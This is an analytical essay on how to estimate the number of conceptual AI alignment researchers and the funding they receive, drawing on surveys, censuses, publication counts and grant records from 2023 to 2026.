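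Most connectors can also design and run experiments, so they aren't the same as theorists. Still, weak demand from employers would tend to push theorists into independent work, where a census of organisations would miss them.

Other surveys are even less use for counting:

- For *Expert Survey*, 53 specialists rated 105 research areas by importance and tractability. These are priorities, not jobs.
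- *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* is about opinions too, and a commenter named MIRI's circle and multi-agent researchers among the groups that its sample might not represent.
- *Fill out this census* is really a recruitment form that passes people's details to over 100 potential employers and cofounders. A theorist with a secure job has little reason to complete it.
- AE Studio's companion survey of about 250 effective altruists deliberately excluded anyone in technical alignment.
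- The LessWrong community survey samples a website's readers, so even a perfect question about alignment theory would only give the share of readers who do it.

### From a share to a total

Suppose a future survey did ask, and 12 of 120 respondents (10%) said they mainly did conceptual work. To estimate the number of people from that share, we would also need the size of the field and some idea of who chose to answer.

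If theorists were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, the 12 theorists should count for only a third as much, or 4, against 108 other researchers. Their true share would be 4 out of 112, or 3.6%. If theorists were only a third as likely to answer, the 12 should count as 36, and their share would be 36 out of 144, or 25%. In general, if *s* is the share in the sample and theorists are *r* times as likely to answer:

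True share = *s* ÷ (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*))

The table applies this to a field of 600 people, roughly the size in McAleese's census, and to a field of 2,000, a low reading of Todd's "thousands".

| How likely theorists were to answer | True share | Theorists in a field of 600 | Theorists in a field of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as likely as others | 3.6% | 21 | 71 |
| Equally likely | 10% | 60 | 200 |
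| A third as likely | 25% | 150 | 500 |

So the same 10% could mean 21 theorists or 500. The 10% is itself uncertain, because even a random sample of 120 from a large field would only narrow the share to about 5–15%. A larger sample would reduce this sampling error but wouldn't fix the bias in who answers.

A survey advertised on LessWrong probably overrepresents theorists, because so much of their work appears there or on the Alignment Forum. The form's length may also deter the busiest people. One reader timed it at 30 minutes, although AE Studio had advertised 10 to 15.

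A survey can give a minimum. If 12 people truthfully say they do conceptual work, at least 12 people do. It can also give a maximum when the organiser knows how many people could have answered. The 72 replies to MATS's 2024 survey imply about 157 alumni, and the 29% doing independent research come to 21 people. The total number of alumni doing independent research is therefore between 21 and 106, depending on how many of the 85 who didn't reply were doing it too. That range is wide, but it doesn't depend on a guess about the size of the field.

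The number of interested people can also grow while their share stays the same. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 878 applications for the seventh cohort and 2,210 for the tenth. If 31% had ticked "Theory" both times, the number of people interested would have grown from about 270 to about 690.

### Links, labels and papers

Publication counts have a similar problem, and they also depend on how thoroughly someone searched. The shallow reviews contain about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. "We looked harder and the field has grown," Arb Research explains. If the field grew by 20% in 2025, as Arb Research estimates, growth would account for about 60 of the 500 extra links. The other 440 would have come from more thorough searching or from each person publishing more.

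The search terms greatly affect which theory papers are found. According to the 2025 review's *Methodology* page, the compilers collected preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, along with all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They would have had to find a decision theory paper another way if it met neither condition.

The number of researchers using a label can grow faster than the amount of work it describes. McAleese found 45 researchers with the tag "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profiles in 2022 and over 300 in 2025, and took this as evidence that the field had grown. It probably had, but researchers choose their own tags, and a law professor who has written about technology regulation for years can add this one without changing what they work on. Counting tags can also miss theorists who work on alignment, since they may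 prefer tags like "logic" or "game theory".

Most bibliographic databases don't separate theory from experiment. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) sorts research on the safety of transformative AI into "technical" and "meta" work. The technical category includes both agent foundations and decision theory and robustness and verification, so it can't show a trend in conceptual research. Even the trend in technical work as a whole depends on what the count includes.

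| Technical safety items counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from safety organisations | 73 | 50 | down 32% |
| Formal papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | down 11% |
| With blog posts and other web content | 125 | 161 | up 29% |

Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain the drop in formal papers. They considered the pandemic, delays in finding recent work, and a move towards blog posts as possible causes, but cautioned against drawing strong conclusions. They left web content out of their main analysis because their coverage of it was haphazard. That was reasonable for a database, but it leaves out the format that many conceptual researchers use most. LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication among the MATS alumni surveyed in 2024.

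Publication dates can also mislead about when work was done. "Cheating Death in Damascus," a decision theory paper by Levinstein and Soares, was available by 2017 but came out in a journal only in 2020, so the database lists it under 2020.

*Whose Safety?* gives agent foundations its own category and describes it as having "almost disappeared" by 2025. The number of papers is harder to work out. In 2020, interpretability and understanding made up 55.9% of safety papers and agent foundations 17.6%. If each paper belongs to one group, the smallest sample that gives both percentages is 34 papers, with 19 on interpretability and 6 on agent foundations. The next smallest is 68, with 12 on agent foundations. According to a note to the chart, shares are unstable in any year with fewer than 50 papers.

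The 2025 share is about a thirtieth of the 2020 share, but the number of papers may not have fallen. If the sample had 1,000 safety papers in 2025, 0.6% would be 6 papers, the same as the lowest estimate for 2020. A sample of 300 would give about 2 papers, and a sample of 2,000 would give 12. Even a large error in the 2020 figure would leave a steep fall in share, so the finding is good evidence that agent foundations has become a much smaller part of the published safety literature, but it's poor evidence that fewer people work on it.

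Another reason for caution is that *Whose Safety?* draws on big machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, where conceptual work hardly ever appears, according to adamShimi. Agent foundations' share could shrink as these conferences grow, even if theorists kept posting just as much on their own forums.

Other recent studies use categories too broad to isolate conceptual alignment research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and separates safety from ethics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) sorts 693 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI into eight topics, one of which is alignment as a whole.

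*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) comes closer, because its categories separate "theory proposals" (arguments about how to think about value alignment) from papers that develop a technique. It finds that the literature is mostly of these two kinds. But the review fully analysed only 85 papers, after screening out 87 others, and value alignment is only part of the field. Its categories would be more useful if applied to a complete list of papers and forum posts.

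Even a complete list of papers would be a weaker guide to the number of researchers than it used to be, because AI can now do much of the work of producing a paper. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their processes had "completely changed" in three years. Suppose 12 theorists write two papers each in one year. If only 8 remain a few years later, but each writes four with AI's help, the number of papers will have risen from 24 to 32 even though there are fewer theorists.

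## How much money goes to conceptual work?

The 2025 grants that clearly went to conceptual alignment research add up to about $3 million. In the same year, the field's largest funder committed $351 million to technical AI safety and closely related work. The $3 million is a minimum, because many larger grants pay for theory and experiments together and the main funders don't report theory separately. In July 2026, a new organisation with a strong interest in theory announced a grant of $160 million. The total for 2026 depends mostly on how much of that grant counts as conceptual work.

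### Totals for all AI safety

The Centre for Effective Altruism put worldwide spending on AI safety at about $9 million in 2017. For 2019, 80,000 Hours estimated about $40 million, but counted only money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. For later years, the best evidence comes from funders' announcements and grant databases.

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
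|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $46M | $168M | $351M | over $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | – | over $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30M | – | $34M | $20–40M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4M | over $5M (planned) | – | – |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its figures from 2024 onwards come from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and cover technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people). The $46 million for 2023 is a sum of AI safety grants in its public database, so the change in method probably explains some of the jump to $168 million. The definition stays the same from 2024 onwards, and growth is still very fast. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

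*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), an outside digest of who pays for work in the field, gives $400 million for 2025 rather than the foundation's own figure of $351 million, because it added up the public grants from two of the foundation's funds. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $1 billion for 2025 across every cause, including global health. That total isn't comparable to the $1 billion expected in 2026, which is for AI alone.

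The Survival and Flourishing Fund has grown much less. It recommended $34.33 million in 2025, well above the $10–20 million it had planned. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigned each of the 89 recipients to one or two causes after looking at their websites, and put AI's share of the money at 86%. That comes to about $29.5 million, almost the same as in 2023.

The Long-Term Future Fund is the hardest to track. The bulletin puts it at about $3 million and says it hasn't published a payout report in a long time.

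### Open Philanthropy's technical grants by subject

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) is the most direct attempt to see what the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, was paying for. It takes the grants Open Philanthropy filed under risks from advanced AI, leaves out the policy grants, and sorts the rest by research area. The analysis took a few hours, usually classified a grant from its name alone, and includes a warning that there are definitely errors.

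| Year | Technical grants, excluding evaluations | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1M | – |
| 2023 | $43.4M | down 30% |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8M | down 75% |

The apparent collapse in funding for everything except evaluations depends on a projected figure for 2024, which seems to be scaled up from ten months of grants. With two months of the year left, Open Philanthropy had listed $28 million of technical grants, 68% of which was for evaluations and benchmarks. The remainder is about $9 million for ten months, or $10.8 million when scaled to twelve.

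Grants aren't spread evenly over the year, so this method suits them less well than monthly expenses such as rent or salaries. One batch of Open Philanthropy awards in April 2022, for alignment projects on deep learning systems, made up about a quarter of that year's $62.1 million. A similar batch in December 2024 would have made the projection badly wrong.

An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied to the post that some approved grants weren't on the website yet. They called the $28 million a modest underestimate and said it wasn't directly comparable with the figures for 2022 and 2023. A reader added that the foundation also funded a lot of fieldbuilding through a separate programme, which the post's filter had excluded.

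The foundation's later total of $168 million for 2024 is six times the $28 million, but it can't be used to correct the projection because it includes evaluations, security and the separate fieldbuilding money. No figure within that total corresponds to the $10.8 million.

Even so, the fall was probably real. To match the 2023 figure, the last two months and the unlisted awards would have had to add $34 million in non-evaluation grants. That is more than Open Philanthropy had listed for all technical work in the first ten months, so a "modest" underestimate wouldn't account for the fall. A shortage of grantmakers may have been one reason for it. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical grants at the foundation, wrote that this shortage had limited its technical safety funding for a year or two. He also said that when the foundation looked for projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few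 excellent ones that were ready to start.

The 83% fall from 2022 to 2024 is in funding for everything outside evaluations, so it doesn't show how much funding for theory changed. Theory is charted as one of five clusters, but the text doesn't give a separate dollar sum for it. Theory got at most about $9 million in the first ten months of 2024, and probably much less, because that sum also covered interpretability, robustness, forecasting and fieldbuilding. The 2022 peak is also weak evidence about theory funding, since the April batch was for work on deep learning systems, and presumably little of that work was conceptual.

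The grant databases don't always agree. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives the April batch as $16,604,737, while Open Philanthropy's page with the same title gives $14,459,002. The $2.1 million difference is small relative to funding for the whole field, but it would be a large sum in conceptual research.

### Funding for single agendas and people

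The shallow reviews included funding for some agendas. For QACI, the plan to write an AI's goal entirely in mathematics, the 2023 edition listed at least $438,000 and the 2024 edition listed $55,000, a fall of 87%. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that anyone stopped work. $438,000 would support three people at $60,000 a year each for almost two and a half years, so a team of that size would not have needed a second large grant in 2024.

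The 2024 edition lists $123,000 in funding and an estimated 3 FTEs for the learning-theoretic agenda. That is $41,000 per FTE, well below the $60,000 that Adam Shimi got for a year of independent work. Either the compilers missed some of the agenda's funding, or its researchers were living partly on other money. The compilers stopped collating funding for the 2025 edition, so the series doesn't show how the agenda's funding changed after 2024.

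Lists that name individual researchers are more useful. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a total of $1.42 million for John Wentworth, David Lorell, James Payor, the Eisenstat Research Program and CORAL. If all five do conceptual work, that is just under 5% of the fund's money for AI. The list may well include other theorists whose work is harder to recognise from a project title.

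Another grant, awarded by Open Philanthropy in May 2025, gave $1.65 million over three years for computer scientist Scott Aaronson's research on AI safety and computational complexity theory (the study of how difficult problems are to compute). Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* reproduces the text of the award.

These six awards add up to $3.07 million, or 0.8% of what Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to AI safety in 2025, using Coefficient's own total. This is a minimum, and someone who read both grant lists carefully could surely raise it.

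### One grant, many possible totals

Honest estimates of total funding can differ widely depending on how they count the $160 million grant to Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the grant's announcement to the second week of July.

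According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is certain. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. For illustration, this section assumes that Resolution spends the $108 million evenly over three years from July 2026 and that half of it supports conceptual work.

| What someone records ($ million) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
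|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole award, in the year of the award | 160 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The certain part, in the year of the award | 108 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The certain part, as Resolution spends it | 18 | 36 | 36 | 18 |
| The conceptual half of that spending | 9 | 18 | 18 | 9 |

The figure for 2026 could be anywhere from $9 million to $160 million, depending on how the money is counted. The top row looks like a record year followed by a collapse, while the bottom row looks like growth followed by two steady years. Either could be charted as "funding for alignment theory", even though both cover the same researchers.

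The weakest assumption is that half the money supports conceptual work, and it's hard to improve. Resolution plans both theory and experiments, and its areas of interest range from agent foundations and complexity theory to experiments on the personalities of language models. It also wants to automate a lot of the research, so some of the grant will pay AI companies for the use of their models, including models that help prove theorems. Under a definition based on what the work produces, spending on those theorem-proving models counts as spending on conceptual research, even though it doesn't employ any theorists.

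The money also supports fewer people than its size suggests. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 FTEs within two years. At $36 million a year, it would spend $450,000 to $900,000 per FTE, including computing and support staff. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* estimates that $1 million from the Long-Term Future Fund pays for roughly ten person-years, or about $100,000 each.

General support grants to smaller organisations are also hard to classify. Open Philanthropy gave the Alignment Research Center $1.25 million over two years for general support. ARC is a theoretical group, but it used to house an evaluations team as well, which received a separate $325,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023. Counting the whole $1.25 million as funding for theory would mean guessing that ARC spent none of it on evaluations.

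Resolution's $108 million includes a small budget for grants to other groups. If it gives away $5 million and the recipients report those grants, adding their figures to Resolution's will count that $5 million twice. Older funders' totals already overlap in this way. Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million in 2023, and the fund granted $6.67 million that year, so adding the two funders' totals could count up to $3.1 million twice. Lightcone Commons, a newer fund, expects to give $20 million in 2026. Its initial funders include Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and Jaan Tallinn, who also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

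Some salaries also never appear in grant records. The UK AI Security Institute employed several of Resolution's researchers before they left to found it. Grant records will show a large increase in funding for their work in 2026, but part of that increase is charity money replacing salaries the government used to pay.

Company theorists are missing for the same reason. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times at Redwood Research, according to tax returns, so doubling a salary gives a reasonable rough estimate of what an employee costs. This method put the cost of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture in 2023 at about $32 million a year (range $19–54 million). Nobody has split that between theory and experiments. But if those companies had just five theorists in total, each paid $300,000, they would cost $3 million a year, about as much as all six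 identifiable grants from 2025 combined.

An organisation can also spend money it raised in earlier years. In 2021 MIRI received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. If it had spent $5 million a year and raised nothing else, those gifts would have lasted almost four years. A chart of new grants would show MIRI receiving nothing for most of that period, and would not change if the money then ran out and the staff left.

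Finally, recipients don't always get the full amount they are awarded. Many applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 took part or all of their recommendation as a matching pledge, which pays only when other people donate. To get all of a $300,000 pledge, a recipient has to raise $100,000 elsewhere if the pledge pays $3 for each dollar raised, or $600,000 if it pays 50 cents. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund's database listed $1.5 million for alignment theory research by Lionel Levine at Cornell. The fund closed that November when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt, and the entry doesn't show how much of the grant Levine received or kept.

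### Calls for proposals

Calls for proposals also show funders' attitudes to theory. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas, and the foundation expected to spend roughly $40 million on technical safety research over five months. It marked eight areas as favourites and three as areas where it would set a high bar. Two of those three cover work that is conceptual or often is: clearer thinking about the risks from powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

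Foundational research on the nature of agency came under the first of these. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the 21 areas, explains the high bar by saying that the topic has "historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and that the foundation might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. A theorist with a good proposal could therefore have been turned away because nobody at the foundation could judge it.

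The foundation was more open to mathematical work on neural networks. It starred the problem of estimating how often a model will misbehave when the misbehaviour is too rare to find by sampling, and recommended it to researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds. It did not star the theory of inductive biases (why training leads a network to generalise in one way and not another). Applicants in that area had to check that real networks don't commonly violate their theoretical claims, so a proposal with no experiments would have had trouble getting funded.

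The call didn't set a budget for each area. An equal split would have given each area about $1.9 million, so the two conceptual areas would have received $3.8 million together, just under 10% of the total. They very likely got less, because the foundation advised applicants with more than one idea to avoid the areas marked with a dagger.

The other large call was more clearly aimed at theorists. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the institute deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates, including information theory, cryptography, complexity theory, economic theory and game theory.

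By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received over 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 of the applications and funded 60. One grant goes to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will apply the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes another, for which Benjamin Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. Other winners are mainly building things, such as the AI system designed to be safe from the start that LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing.

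UK AISI hasn't published a split of its funding between theory and experiment. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives OpenAI's contribution as $7.5 million, which UK AISI lists as £5.6 million. At that rate, the £27 million is about $36 million. If only a tenth of it supports conceptual work, that is $3.6 million, more than the six identifiable grants from 2025 combined. A third would be $12 million.

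The project's $36 million fund already includes OpenAI's $7.5 million, so adding the two counts that money twice and makes the total 21% too high. The fund also includes a smaller contribution, described in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026), that supports four Canadian projects.

It isn't entirely clear how much of the money the institute has awarded. In February it described £27 million as the total available, and the government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), mentioned a second round to come. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that the first round awarded over £27 million and that a similar programme is unlikely to run in 2026. If the first round used the full £27 million, the average grant was about £450,000.

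Coefficient Giving has become more willing to fund mathematics. Besides the Resolution grant, it approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It made the decision 12 days after the first conversation. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute plans to develop precise, reusable methods for quantifying AI risks (Hemmadi, 2026). Whether this counts as conceptual alignment research will depend on which problems its mathematicians choose to work on.

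Both of these large grants go to organisations, so a theorist who wants to work alone needs another source of funding. Lightcone Commons aims to run four funding rounds a year. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind looks for people who want to found ambitious new safety projects, which is different from doing theoretical research alone. Resolution is hiring, but it doesn't currently plan to recruit researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and it acknowledges that this could reduce those researchers' opportunities. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants as small as $5,000 to individuals and independent researchers. But *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that the fund is in a transitional period and funding may be delayed, and the fund's managers have announced that it will close.

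## Has capacity shrunk, or only its share?

Organisations very probably employed fewer people to do conceptual alignment research in 2025 than in 2023, and those people made up a smaller share of the technical AI safety workforce. It is harder to say whether less research got done, because some theorists who lost their jobs kept working on the same problems without an employer. By late 2026 new teams had created about as many jobs as had been lost, but the rest of the field had kept growing.

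### How a share can fall while the number rises

Let *C* be the number of conceptual FTEs and *T* the number of FTEs in all of technical AI safety, so that the conceptual share is *C*/*T*. If *C* grows at a yearly rate *c* and *T* at a yearly rate *t*, then after *n* years:

Share after *n* years = share now × ((1 + *c*) ÷ (1 + *t*))ⁿ

The share falls whenever *c* is smaller than *t*. The number of conceptual researchers falls only if *c* is negative.

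The table starts with 20 conceptual FTEs in a field of 500, a share of 4%. The whole field then grows at 21% a year, the rate McAleese fitted to the 2025 census, and has about 1,300 FTEs after five years.

| Yearly change in conceptual FTEs | Conceptual FTEs after five years | Share after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Up 21% | 52 | 4.0% |
| Up 10% | 32 | 2.5% |
| No change | 20 | 1.5% |
| Down 10% | 12 | 0.9% |

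If *C* stays constant, the share halves in about 3.6 years. Even if *C* grows by 10% a year, the share still halves in 7.3 years, by which time the number of theorists has doubled and the field has quadrupled. Someone who worked in the field through those years would see theorists fall from one researcher in 25 to one in 50, and might well describe theory as dying out.

### The same census in 2023 and 2025

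*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists the founding year of every organisation and the closing year of the three that closed, which is enough to calculate totals for earlier years. The table uses the narrow and broad definitions from the 2025 recount and adds the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University research institute that closed in 2024, to the broad total for 2023.

| | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
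|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual FTEs, narrow | 22 | 12 | down 45% |
| Conceptual FTEs, broad | 54 | 37 | down 31% |
| All technical FTEs | 522 | 604 | up 16% |
| Narrow share | 4.2% | 2.0% | |
| Broad share | 10.3% | 6.1% | |

Capacity seems to have shrunk in absolute terms under both definitions, but very few organisations account for the decline. The narrow total fell only because it lost MIRI's 10 FTEs. The broad total lost the same 10, lost another 10 when FHI closed, and gained 3 when Softmax opened.

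Including FHI is debatable because McAleese classified it as miscellaneous technical research, and its 10 FTEs may not all have done theory. Without FHI, the broad total falls 16% over the period, from 44 to 37.

Every other conceptual group has the same size in both years because the census holds each group's size constant, so only openings and closures can change the total. If ARC had doubled its staff in 2024, or CORAL had lost half of its 2 FTEs, the totals for 2023 and 2025 would still differ by the same amount.

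The rule also affects the total for the field. The total grows by 16% over two years, or less than 8% a year, far below the fitted rate of 21%, partly because the model leaves out any growth at organisations that already existed in 2023. If the field grew by 21% a year, it had about 413 FTEs in 2023 and the narrow share was 5.3% instead of 4.2%, so the share would have fallen further than the table shows.

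In the published totals, the share fell from 4.2% in 2023 to 2.0% in 2025, partly because the field grew and partly because MIRI was removed from the narrow count. If that count had stayed at 22, field growth alone would have lowered the share to 3.6%. About three quarters of the fall therefore comes from removing one row, MIRI, and depends on whether its 10 FTEs really disappeared.

### Where the people at MIRI and FHI went

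MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that the Agent Foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI did not say how many people were leaving. The figure of 10 is McAleese's guess for MIRI's technical research as a whole, and in the 2022 census the same guess had bounds of 5 and 20.

MIRI's leaders, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of research would produce significant results in time. They considered refocusing the team or making it an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella. If they had made it independent, a later census would probably have recorded one group closing and another opening, with little change in the total.

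Lack of money doesn't explain the decision. MIRI (2024) reported in its end-of-year update that it expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025, within its 2019 to 2023 range of $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year, but on communications and policy instead of theory. The loss of the team is therefore not visible in MIRI's total budget.

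The update also shows that the census has the wrong date for much of the loss. MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, three years before the team left, and started moving into communications and governance in 2023. If the research staff had already shrunk by 2023, less of the decline happened between then and 2025. MIRI also didn't stop supporting alignment research completely. Rob Bensinger wrote under the newsletter that MIRI still sponsored some, but that its leaders weren't hopeful enough about agent foundations to keep paying for it. Bensinger himself thought it was good on balance for such work to exist.

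Abram Demski, another member of the team, wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) a little over a month after losing the job. Demski still had no funding but planned to continue the same research on tiling agents (how an agent can keep important properties, such as safety, when it modifies itself). Dealing with MIRI's decision, and then with grant and job applications, had taken up much of Demski's research time in the first half of 2024. If "much" means half, Demski alone lost a quarter of an FTE-year before the census recorded a closure.

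Demski also set up a page for monthly donations. The highest tier at first seems to have been $50 a month. At that rate, Demski would need 100 supporters to reach the $60,000 a year that the Long-Term Future Fund had paid some independent researchers. Readers persuaded Demski to add higher tiers, and someone promptly took one at $500. Grant databases would not include any of this money.

Two years later Demski and Garrabrant were colleagues again. Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, published no later than early September 2026, lists five members: Gillen, Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. The team intends to work in the spirit of the old MIRI group.

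The projects suggest that research continued during the gap. One will build on "Condensation", Eisenstat's theory of concepts, and another is related to Demski's "Understanding Trust". Arb Research lists both works among the outputs for 2025, along with a paper that Garrabrant co-wrote. For that year, the census lists no technical researchers at MIRI and has no separate row for Eisenstat, Demski or Garrabrant.

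Much less is clear about FHI. The census lists 10 FTEs and the year FHI closed, but not who the staff were or where they went. Counting all ten as conceptual researchers who gave up research would overstate the loss, because some may have stayed in the field after the closure and not all of them did conceptual work.

A few reasonable changes to the published rows show how much the narrow decline depends on these details. The changes use the 2022 census's lower bound for MIRI and assume that Dovetail still consisted only of its founder, Alex Altair, in 2023.

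| Change to the published rows | 2023 | 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 12 | down 45% |
| Dovetail had 1 FTE in 2023 | 18 | 12 | down 33% |
| MIRI had 5 FTEs in 2023 | 17 | 12 | down 29% |
| Demski and Garrabrant count as 2 FTEs in 2025 | 22 | 14 | down 36% |
| All three changes | 13 | 14 | up 8% |

I don't expect all three to be exactly right, and other assumptions make the fall steeper. With the upper bound of 20 FTEs for MIRI, the total drops from 32 to 12, a fall of more than 60%.

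### Who has arrived since

Resolution is by far the largest possible source of new capacity, but it began mostly with people moving from other organisations. Its launch post, published when it was still called Sequent, names seven founders. Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. More researchers from both organisations were to follow. Arb Research had already listed Irving and Pfau under asymptotic guarantees in 2025, so they changed employer rather than entering the field.

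People who move between organizations can still change the count. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 461*, Clark calls Timaeus an "alignment theory startup", but McAleese counted its 8 FTEs under interpretability. If a later census counts Resolution under theory, people who moved there from Timaeus will enter the theory total for the first time, even if they still study the same things.

Resolution's growth plans also became more ambitious. Its original target was 40 to 80 FTEs within two years, but a later job notice, Effective Altruism's *Operations Staff*, describes an organisation "scaling to 60+ staff in six months". Some of those staff will run the organisation rather than do research, and many of the researchers will run experiments. Even the philosophy role, advertised in Effective Altruism's *Research Scientist (Philosophy)* with a deadline of 30 September 2026, involves connecting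 conceptual questions to experiments and evaluations.

ARC has had fewer arrivals and departures. Its founder, Paul Christiano, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 and returned to ARC in 2026. ARC's team page lists five full-time researchers: Jacob Hilton, Eric Neyman, Victor Lecomte, George Robinson and Wilson Wu. Arb Research's 2025 list also has five names, but with Mark Xu, whom the team page lists as a collaborator, in place of Wu.

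The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is another possible addition. It plans to develop precise definitions of safety, mechanisms with guarantees that can be analysed, and proofs of what is impossible. That would be conceptual work by any definition used here, though RESI also plans demonstrations in real systems. Its founders include researchers from cryptography, who, unlike Resolution's founders, would add to the number of people working on alignment theory.

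The ledger covers the changes that most directly affect conceptual work. "Posts" means FTEs in organisations, so when someone loses a job and carries on independently, that counts as a lost post but not a lost researcher.

| When | Change | Posts | What happened to the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From late 2020 | MIRI scales back alignment research | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2024 | FHI closes | −10 | Unclear |
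| Mid-2024 | MIRI's Agent Foundations team leaves | −10 | At least two continue, then join Resolution |
| 2024, then 2026 | Christiano leaves for government and returns to ARC | −1, then +1 | Same person |
| 2023 to 2025 | Dovetail grows from one person | +1 to +4 | Includes newcomers to the field |
| 2025 | Softmax opens | +3 | Unclear |
| By 2025 | UK AI Security Institute works on asymptotic guarantees | +5 to +10 | Some move to Resolution in 2026 |
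| By June 2026 | Google DeepMind does some agent foundations work | Unclear | Unclear |
| June 2026 | Resolution launches with seven founders | 0 | All move from existing groups |
| By September 2026 | Resolution forms its Agent Foundations team | +5 | At least two come from the old MIRI team |
| By late 2026 | RESI starts | Unclear | Some founders come from cryptography |

Excluding Christiano's, which cancel out, the rows with numbers add up to 20 posts lost and 14 to 22 gained, a net change of −6 to +2. This leaves out Google DeepMind's theorists, whom *PSA* mentions without a number, and any further hiring at Resolution. If Resolution hired ten conceptual researchers from outside the field, the net change would be +4 to +12.

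The table doesn't measure the whole field. The FHI row probably overstates the loss of theory, and the UK institute's row may include people who already did similar work elsewhere. But given these figures, it is hard to argue from the 2024 closure of MIRI's team alone that theory was still shrinking in late 2026.

The narrow total in the next census could depend heavily on how the compiler classifies Resolution. Suppose Resolution has 60 staff, the other rows stay the same, and each organisation again gets a single category. The total would rise from 12 to 72 if Resolution were listed under theory, but stay at 12 if it were listed under miscellaneous research, which would still leave out the five people on the Agent Foundations team.

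### How large a fall would stand out

Suppose someone compiling these figures makes a fresh estimate each year, with an independent error of about 30%. The 30% is an assumption based on insiders' corrections to the 2025 rows, which ranged from about 25% to 80%. Nobody has measured the error for conceptual research as a whole.

Errors like this are proportional, so it's easiest to compare the two years using logarithms. The errors combine as follows:

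√(0.30² + 0.30²) ≈ 0.42

By the usual 95% standard, a change stands out from estimation error if it is more than 1.96 times that amount, or 0.83 on the logarithmic scale. Since *e*^(−0.83) is about 0.44, the count would have to fall by more than about 56% to meet that standard.

A fall from 22 to 12 FTEs is 45%, which doesn't reach the threshold. With these errors, the two counts are consistent with anything from a 76% fall to a 25% rise. The count would have to rise from 12 to about 28 for growth to be detectable, so a return to 22 wouldn't be enough.

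Smaller errors would help, but estimates for a small field would have to be very precise. To detect a 20% fall, each estimate would need an error of no more than about 8%, which is one person in a group of 12.

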